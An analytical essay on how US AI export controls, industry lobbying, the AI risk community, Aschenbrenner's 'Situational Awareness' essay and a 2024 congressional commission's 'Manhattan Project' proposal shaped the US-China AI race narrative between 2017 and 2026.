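On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could keep buying with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. All other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, got quotas. The standard quota through 2027 was 790 million points on the government's performance scale, or roughly 50,000 H100s per country. Some companies could get more by accepting security conditions.

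The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Companies would need a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The rule did not cover openly published weights.

The threshold for restricting exports of model weights was again 10²⁶ calculations, which the 2023 executive order had used to determine which American companies had to send the government a safety report. The measure comes from compute governance, and a traditional export control official seems unlikely to have invented it. But the number had been public for over a year, so a drafter with no interest in AI catastrophe could have copied it from the executive order.

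The rule was also meant to stop smugglers, who were getting Nvidia chips into China through other countries. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* reported that officials were especially concerned about Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Any administration that took the 2022 ban seriously would have had to act against the smuggling, though not necessarily by setting chip quotas for most of the world.

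Some of the reasoning did depend on AGI. According to Time, some officials had argued for years that the first superpower to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. When Nvidia objected that the rule would hand its customers to Chinese competitors, Allen replied that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even a huge investment into advanced chips, and that China did not have that long if AGI was near. His reply fails if AGI is 20 years away, because China would have time to build its industry and the quotas would have given it customers.

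Hawks were divided over the rule. In December 2024, while it was still pending, Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien argued that it would "cede the AI market to China" and drive a wedge between the United States and its partners, Axios reported. Ordinary hawkishness was therefore not a clear reason to support the rule, while people who expected AGI soon had a particular reason to want it. By the content test, the rule looks more like the work of Biden's computing-power specialists than the 2023 and 2024 updates do. But there is much less evidence about who wrote it than about who wrote the executive order, and Trump's officials repealed it before companies had to comply.

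### What Biden's officials said about China

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gathered officials from across the government to rehearse an AI arms race with China. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* says the scenarios included trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, but Sullivan revealed that every scenario assumed the export controls would stay in place, and admitted that this may have been a "failure of imagination".

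The exercise took place before RAND's 2023 grants and before the Horizon fellows were working on Schumer's AI legislation, so neither can explain it. The CSET group was already in the White House and could have influenced it. But Sullivan had formed his view of China before he knew of their plans. According to The Wire China, he and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's Asia adviser, had declared the era of engagement with China over in 2019. His staff added persistence. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that during crises elsewhere, the people he had assigned to long-term problems kept "banging on my door" about matters such as chip controls.

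The bluntest evidence about the administration's motives is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), by two journalists who had spoken privately with Biden's senior team. They wrote that every one of those conversations "came back to China". Officials had real concerns about misinformation and jobs, but in private they said, in effect, that only keeping China from winning mattered.

The journalists were paraphrasing people they did not name, and "every" is probably too strong. Reed ran a White House meeting on AI scheduled three times a week. According to his profile, the national security officials were fixated on China, while the economic officials worried about regulation and Reed worried about fakes and fraud. But Biden used similar language in public, saying on 13 January 2025 that the United States "must stay in the lead" on AI and must not let China dominate (Khalid, 2025).

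Sullivan does not fit the idea that fear of AI catastrophe produced the race. "I personally am not an AI doomer," he told Axios. In the same interview he urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he imagines a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its creators never intended, threatening humanity. He then recalls how hard he worked to keep the American lead. He seems to have feared both misaligned AI and the loss of that lead, and to have seen no need to choose between the two concerns.

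### Attacked from both sides

Critics on the left, most fully in Jacobin, charge that the AI risk community pushed Washington into confrontation with China, while critics on the right charge that it tried to restrain American AI. In a letter to Matheny, Cruz called the executive order a plan to control speech and said it would discourage innovation and protect established companies. He overstated his case. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife. Section 4 of the order also left companies free to release a model after reporting on it.

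Raji and Cruz agree on little else, but both thought the network's proposals would help the leading AI companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, disagreed, telling Politico that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller competitors. He also denied that the foundation or its grantees were motivated by money. RAND said its guidelines prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

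The left and the right are describing different policies, and both charges can be partly true. Someone who wants to stop advanced AI from spreading before anybody can control it has reason to support chip controls abroad and oversight at home. Biden's government gave such people binding restrictions on what China could buy, but its domestic oversight consisted of a reporting requirement for American developers and an institute they could decline to work with.

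## Companies and the China argument, 2017–2026

AI companies have warned Washington about China since at least 2017, and they have had far more money than the AI risk community. *When the Chips are Down*, a paper that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim posted in April 2026, makes the fullest case against them. It traces how the industry used the idea of a race with China to advance an agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu drew on the paper for much of the Transformer article about how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that it was in a race.

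Liu's article divides the story into three periods. After China published its AI plan in 2017, technology and defence companies began citing it. Under Biden, the article attributes influence to a group that includes Eric Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Under Trump, it attributes influence to a different group around the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of Trump's AI officials had worked for or with them. Some of the people blamed for the Biden period belong to the AI risk community or took its money, so the article is only partly an alternative to the view that safety advocates caused the race.

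The authors also have ties to that community. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to it. Hashim edits Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and Liu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which Open Philanthropy also funds.

The article wrongly says that the October 2022 controls covered model weights as well as chips and chipmaking equipment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists only advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support. Lennart Heim of RAND, speaking in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, also describes the 2022 measures as controls on AI chips. Washington first tried to control weights with the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The error makes the 2022 policy look more like an attempt to control AGI itself than it was.

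### A sales pitch and a Senate hearing

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, sought billions of dollars in government money so that OpenAI could keep pace with China. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he claimed to American intelligence officials that the Chinese already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This judgement about Altman's motive doesn't prove that he disbelieved the claim. The pitch evidently failed to persuade that official, and OpenAI later got billions of dollars from Microsoft.

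Altman's pitch makes it harder to separate the industry from the AI risk community. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, founded partly out of worry about what AGI could do, and Open Philanthropy awarded it a $30 million grant that same year. Under the broad definition, the pitch would count as the community's own and would be one of the clearest cases of a member using China to ask for money.

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies a strategic and competitive threat, and warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind them. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. By 2018, Facebook's interest in China and the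 politics in Washington had both changed.

Congress did not pass a general privacy law afterwards. It had failed to pass one for years before anybody in the industry mentioned Chinese AI, so the warning probably made little difference. But it showed other executives how to shift the discussion at a hearing from their own conduct to a foreign rival.

### Selling to the Pentagon

Defence contractors had a more direct use for the argument. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic comparing the contest over technology with the space race. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won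 one worth $249 million.

The order of events weakens the claim that companies such as Scale created the Pentagon's demand for AI. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and Google decided to leave the project in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2019 Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, was still appealing to technology companies for help. Scale got its contract in 2022, and Wang gave that testimony in 2023.

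Contractors could still have affected how much the Pentagon spent, and they clearly affected who received the money. By 2025 the leading labs had become contractors too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign of the government's interest in military AI. A company with such a contract has a financial reason to welcome talk of a military contest, whether or not it helped start that talk.

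### The argument against regulation

After ChatGPT's release, the China argument became most useful to companies that wanted to avoid new rules. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk. Woodhouse observes in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that three of Andreessen's five recommendations amounted to a request to leave AI unregulated.

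*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, provides the best evidence that legislators adopted companies' arguments. It found that industry witnesses linked American values with unrestricted AI development and presented countries as rivals, and that several senators then made the same link. One chief executive warned the senators against copying China's regulations, which associated regulation itself with China.

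This sequence is stronger evidence of persuasion than a list of company statements would be. But witnesses at a hearing speak before senators question them, so the format partly explains it. Many senators had also been hostile to China for years. By May 2025, when Altman testified about competitiveness, the China argument was already familiar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, as saying that America must win against China. Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

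AI Now Institute points out that Sam Altman went from telling Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The Chinese threat changed far less than his position did between 2023 and 2024. The larger change was that lawmakers were now considering actual bills.

The most important bill was California's SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The China argument may therefore have influenced him less than ordinary lobbying about jobs and investment in California.

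People in the AI risk community had helped write SB 1047 and campaigned for it, and their opponents used the race with China to argue against it. Any advocate who had told Washington that AI would decide the balance of power now had to answer the same argument.

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times and cites it to support every proposal, by Transformer's count. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. It also wanted a voluntary partnership with Washington to replace state laws it considered burdensome, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with them.

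The plan that followed in July called for faster construction, more government use of AI and fewer state rules. That is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the officials who wrote the plan already held these views, and some came from the same investment circles as the companies.

Companies backed the argument with campaign money. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees of its own and funded a campaign group called the American Edge Project. The group's advertisements called for protecting America's competitive edge, and its chief executive warned that differing state laws would help China surge ahead.

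### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of companies influencing a federal decision came in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, reports that the idea of vetting advanced models had gained support because banks and other institutions feared how good AI was becoming at finding flaws in software. Officials kept mentioning Mythos, a model Anthropic had not made widely available.

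The draft executive order was mild. Companies would have volunteered their most advanced models for government review between 14 and 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which draws on reports in Politico and the New York Times. Trump nevertheless told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

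Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the postponement followed a push from Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies and Sacks's investment firm did not immediately respond to Reuters. Industry advocates also worried that a review could delay new models and cut into profits.

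Trump signed an order anyway by 2 June. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to allow up to 30 days for review. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who called it "a scaled back, slightly weaker version" of what people had expected. If Semafor is right, the companies got a delay of less than two weeks and cut the longest possible review under a voluntary scheme by two-thirds.

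That is a modest result, but the evidence for it is unusually good. The report names the people who intervened, the decision changed within hours, and the president gave the race with China as his reason. He also talked about investment and jobs, so the race may have been only the most presentable of several reasons. As a guess, the push raised the chance of the order being weakened or delayed from 30% to 90%, which makes Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks about 67% responsible.

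Zuckerberg pitched the White House's voluntary AI accord to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it himself, according to reports in September (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). No one in the AI risk community is known to have had that kind of access to Trump.

### The companies that wanted to sell to China

Chipmakers wanted to keep selling to China. Nvidia failed to stop the 2022 export controls and continued to call such rules "misguided". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also opposed tighter controls. In 2025 Nvidia regained some access to the Chinese market.

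Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of a race. Woodhouse quotes him telling CNN in 2025 that he did not think it mattered in the end who got there first. This view suited his business, since he was trying to sell chips to both sides. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the three months to late July 2026, about 8% of its revenue.

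Phenomenal World offers a business explanation for the wider shift in policy. It argues that Washington now promotes exports of the whole "American AI technology stack" because American technology executives had earned all they could from hardware controls and began looking abroad. This may be true of the cloud companies, but it is not true of the chip and equipment makers, who never thought the controls were profitable and said so from the start.

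Jensen Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November 2026 provided a rough test of the company's influence. He resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. US officials reportedly suspected a woman close to him of passing information to Beijing, which China denied. Four days later, the Commerce Department set out a rule restricting Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. This route to chips is probably more important than smuggling, according to *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* in the Hindustan Times. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 23 November (Dotson 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*).

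The episode is consistent with Huang having held the rule back, and so with Nvidia having had some form of veto, but there are several other explanations. Officials rarely write an export rule in four days, so work on this one had probably begun earlier. The scandal had itself made Chinese spying front-page news, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was publicly blaming the commerce secretary for moving slowly on restrictions.

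### Which outcomes lobbying can explain

Most of the industry opposed export controls, so its lobbying cannot explain why the US adopted them, and it later helped to loosen them. Some executives wanted to slow China but did not want the controls. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg endorsing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026, although a trade group that represents Meta had resisted export controls, the main policy for slowing China.

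Lobbying explains acceleration much better, particularly lighter regulation, where the companies had a strong motive, plenty of money and direct access. Even here, the China argument may get too much credit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey, quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. They were spending their investors' money to beat one another, and would have continued if China had abandoned AI. They mostly needed permits, electricity and no new rules from Washington.

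Scholars disagree over who drives talk of an AI race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that officials and policy pundits were largely driving the narrative, because they saw AI as having military uses. It also reports critics' view that the narrative serves technology firms and defence contractors. A review of this kind will tend to find officials and think tanks more than lobbyists, who publish less of what they say. But the dates support the paper's conclusion, because the Pentagon was worried about a technology race with China in 2014, three years before Altman's pitch.

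Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is true, companies were exploiting an existing fear. They spread it to new subjects, such as copyright and state consumer law. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, similarly writes that no conspiracy is necessary, since security hawks and large technology firms often both want fewer constraints and faster deployment.

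### Anthropic's case for denial

Anthropic is the main exception. Its founders came out of the AI risk community, and it has lobbied to keep chips from China while most of the industry lobbied to sell them there. Amodei set out the strategy behind this lobbying in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called the strategy an "entente" and credited the idea to a RAND draft.

Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and to offer a share of AI's economic benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would grow isolated, until they too were better off ending the competition and accepting the benefits.

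The entente therefore includes acceleration and military adoption as well as denial. This makes it harder to defend Amodei by saying that he only wanted to slow a dangerous competitor, since he also wanted the democracies to move fast and turn their lead into military power. Jason Matheny, who belongs to the community even on the narrow definition, was running RAND by 2024, so the draft is one sign that such ideas had a place in an institution he led. It does not show what Matheny thought of them.

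Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. His case for chip controls depends on how much computing power the best systems will need. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very capable model in January 2025, many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the most powerful systems would soon need millions of chips, which China could not get if the controls held.

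Heim had made much the same argument to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington tightened the controls. That many chips were enough for the systems of the time. He argued that if later systems needed millions of chips, the gap might widen again and China might also struggle to run its models for large numbers of users.

The evidence since then can support either side. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, says that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. A critic could say that a sixteenfold advantage isn't worth a confrontation if it produces a lead of only half a year. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, so better controls would widen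 the gap and make it safer for America to slow down. The disagreement is over how much of China's progress depends on American chips and how much on clever engineering that controls would encourage.

Another objection is that Anthropic contradicts itself. The company favours international governance of AI, which would need China's cooperation, while asking Washington to deny China chips and accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Internet Governance Project (2026) finds it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance", which is too strong. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while CoCom was withholding technology from it, and a government may negotiate more seriously when it is behind. But Beijing has to believe that an agreement would leave it better off, and a strategy whose declared aim is to make rivals give up the contest gives it little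 reason to believe that.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and that nobody specified what advantage China would gain by reaching AGI first. Amodei did name one, military superiority, but he said much less about how a lead in software would turn into weapons and power before the other side could respond.

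Anthropic also benefits commercially from chip controls that hold back Chinese developers, who give away good models that compete with its own. Its stated beliefs would lead it to support the same policy, so its position on chips alone is not enough to tell whether belief or commercial interest matters more. Its record on domestic rules is slightly better evidence. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. A company interested only in profit would have had little reason to do what Anthropic did, although a safety-minded company may also hope that rules will burden its competitors more.

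Anthropic's lobbying came too late to explain the original chip ban of October 2022. The company was founded in 2021 and released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, five months after the ban. In 2025 it argued for keeping the controls tight and Nvidia argued for loosening them, and Nvidia got more of what it wanted. Amodei probably contributed most to the policy of denying China chips through a 2020 paper on scaling laws that he had worked on at OpenAI. The paper persuaded Ben Buchanan that computing power mattered, but it recommended no policy towards China.

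## "Situational Awareness" and the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that drew foreign policy conclusions from AI scaling laws. It predicted AGI by about 2027, followed by a government project to build superintelligence before China could. That November, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Some people in the AI risk community suspected that the essay had led to the recommendation and that they were partly to blame.

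### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, measured AI progress in factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. Together these rates give roughly a factor of ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. His own estimate for the four years to the end of 2027 was higher, about 100,000, which implies annual growth of

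$$100{,}000^{1/4}\approx 17.8.$$

He thought a gain of that size separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He thought it plausible that another such gain, plus tools to turn chatbots into agents, would produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

Aschenbrenner expected those models to then do AI research themselves. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, which he thought would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, a system vastly more capable than people. This forecast depends heavily on how much research can speed up when every copy needs scarce chips for its experiments.

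The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that this technical lead would become military power. Its main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, a gap like the one between the two sides in the Gulf War.

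Aschenbrenner thought such a lead could let a country defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, because better sensors would find the rival's submarines and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, the country that comes second keeps its nuclear deterrent, and losing the race is much less final than Aschenbrenner feared.

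Aschenbrenner described what China could do "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, but did not claim that it was already racing. He wrote that China could make 7-nanometre chips, the grade used in Nvidia's A100. Over the previous decade, it had also built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. It could steal the algorithms it lacked because American labs guarded them badly.

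He argued that a two-year lead would let a country pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would not. He called hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and so would be strongly tempted to cheat. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. It would then share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

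This plan gives China a strong reason to act before the American lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous".

In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubted that a startup could keep out Chinese spies, and he did not want a chief executive to command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon ever built. He wasn't confident that the government would run the project well, but he thought private companies would do worse.

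Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". But in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and argues that starting early would be better than starting late. Predicting that a government will do something can also help bring it about, if officials read the prediction and find it persuasive.

### Aschenbrenner's place in the community

Aschenbrenner came from the AI risk community. According to Fortune, he co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism chapter. He then worked alongside William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, at the FTX Future Fund, a charity whose grants included funding for AI governance research. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was studying how to control systems much smarter than people.

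Aschenbrenner thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for "formative discussions", along with Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the superalignment team. This doesn't show that they agreed with him. But Carl Shulman, a researcher with long-standing ties to AI safety, became director of research at the hedge fund he launched alongside the essay.

By then Aschenbrenner had distanced himself from much of the community. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he credited "doomers" with foresight but called their proposals naive and rejected an indefinite pause. He instead proposed "AGI Realism," which had three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up." The third tenet covers the danger of losing control.

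Many safety researchers felt betrayed by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some people who were very worried about AI catastrophe "basically think he sold out". Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had spread them.

He is a borderline case under the narrow definition of the community. Until April 2024 his pay had come from institutions that fit that definition. It is harder to tell whether catastrophe was still his main concern when he wrote the essay. He gave loss of control a full chapter and made it a reason for wanting a lead, but the policies he recommended suggest that he feared a Chinese victory at least as much.

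### Who read it

The essay reached people close to political power. Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, praised it on social media. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized it for Washington readers within three weeks of its publication, and Lawfare, which publishes analysis for national security lawyers and officials, ran a critique that summer.

Evidence about officials is much vaguer. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, but it names none of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, remembered thinking that "some general or national security person" would read it and demand action. His prediction was well informed, but it doesn't show that any official did so. He later worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences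 would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them.

The essay also appeared too late to explain most of the policies covered so far. The US had restricted chip exports to China 20 months earlier, and Aschenbrenner praised those controls as "incredibly prescient". A governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. Officials who talked to those labs could have heard the same argument without reading the essay.

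### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in Congress appoint its members, who can recommend policies but cannot carry them out. USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) also covered unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East and Taiwan. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and voted to designate ten of its 32 recommendations as particularly important, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

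Their top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that under the plan the Pentagon would also give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence behind this. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections recommending the race. The report did claim that the two countries were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that claim covered many technologies and did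 not show that China was pursuing AGI.

Lovely also found basic errors in the report, which referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI as a system that would be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet only the first criterion, so Congress would not have known when the project had succeeded.

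The idea does not seem to have come from the commission's witnesses. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published. Two of that year's witnesses came from CSET, which had a mixed record on China, but neither is known to have called for a race to AGI.

Jacob Helberg, one of two commissioners who explained their reasons, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely asked him for evidence and got no reply. Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, and Trump later gave him a senior post at the State Department.

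Michael Kuiken, who had advised Chuck Schumer on national security, told Axios in early 2025 that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. He did not claim to know of a Chinese AGI programme. When Axios asked how he had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

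Kuiken's reasoning is hard to test because, if officials should expect to be surprised, a lack of evidence that China is racing is no reason to hold back. The same argument would justify a crash programme in any technology important enough to fear.

Neither man mentioned Aschenbrenner in these remarks. Lovely's article does not report that the commission cited Aschenbrenner either, though Lovely was looking for evidence about China, not the commission's sources. The comparison with the Manhattan Project does not show that the commission borrowed from him, since Sam Altman had used it in 2017. Kuiken's plan for contracts resembles what Aschenbrenner had expected, something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, but Washington usually buys technology through contracts.

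The differences between the essay and the commission's proposal are more revealing. Aschenbrenner wanted secure labs, a clear chain of command, limits on the technology's spread, and a lead that would give America time to work on safety. Lovely saw no plan for controlling AGI in the commission's proposal. Helberg also asserted that China was already racing, which Aschenbrenner had not done. If the commissioners took the idea from the essay, they left out most of what an AI safety advocate would have cared about.

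The essay may still have made the proposal seem less strange. A rough guess is that it raised the chance of the commission making such a recommendation from 30% to 40%, which would give Aschenbrenner about 25% of the responsibility. The community's share is harder to estimate. Its members had long taken AGI seriously when few others did, but by 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta were all publicly trying to build it.

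Congress did not create the programme. The Trump administration later compared an Energy Department project to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment from May 2026, found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions and Washington had loosened export controls. It judged Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. His deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not yet passed, but the proposal had so far led to talk of a race but no acceleration.

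### Was China racing to AGI?

Lovely drew his positive evidence about China mainly from its 2017 AI plan. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, which he estimated at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. A commercial forecast already put China's AI market at $155 billion by then. The target looks like an ordinary industrial goal, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year. Lovely also pointed to Chinese AI regulation and to signs in 2024 that the party's leaders had begun to take AI safety seriously.

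A plan from 2017 reveals little about what China's leaders wanted after ChatGPT, and a secret programme would not appear in public documents. Lovely accepted that public statements were weak evidence and did not claim to have shown that China was not racing. His stronger point was that a commission whose job was to study China had looked and cited no evidence that it was racing.

He later added a comment from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who drew on a report by Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time China hawk. Hsu had met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing and found no interest in an AI arms race. He described a "quiet confidence" that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and then sell it more cheaply. This is one traveller's impression, but a China hawk might have been expected to find more interest in a race.

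China's later plans fit this picture fairly well. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 continued to promote the spread of AI through the economy. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within a few years would probably care less about how many factories and hospitals used today's systems.

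There is evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his aim, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the same of his company. Xi Jinping met leading technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, in February 2025. By then both Chinese and American companies were racing to AGI, and a government that wanted to join in would not have had to start from nothing.

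Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter. "Fiction" is a little too strong if it covers the companies, but it fairly describes Helberg's claim about the Chinese state in 2024. Rendall and colleagues were more careful, concluding in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Their "yet" matters because the commission's advice could have changed Beijing's mind. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, reported the proposed "Manhattan Project-like" initiative nine days after the commission published it, and quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. Gwern asked what America would do if it won a race that no other country was running. He argued that other countries would then know AGI was possible and rush to build their own, and he had seen no plan for what America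 would do in the year or so before they succeeded.

### "We contributed to this"

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued about their own responsibility soon after the report came out. One wrote that an arms race was about the least safe approach possible and that "we contributed to this."

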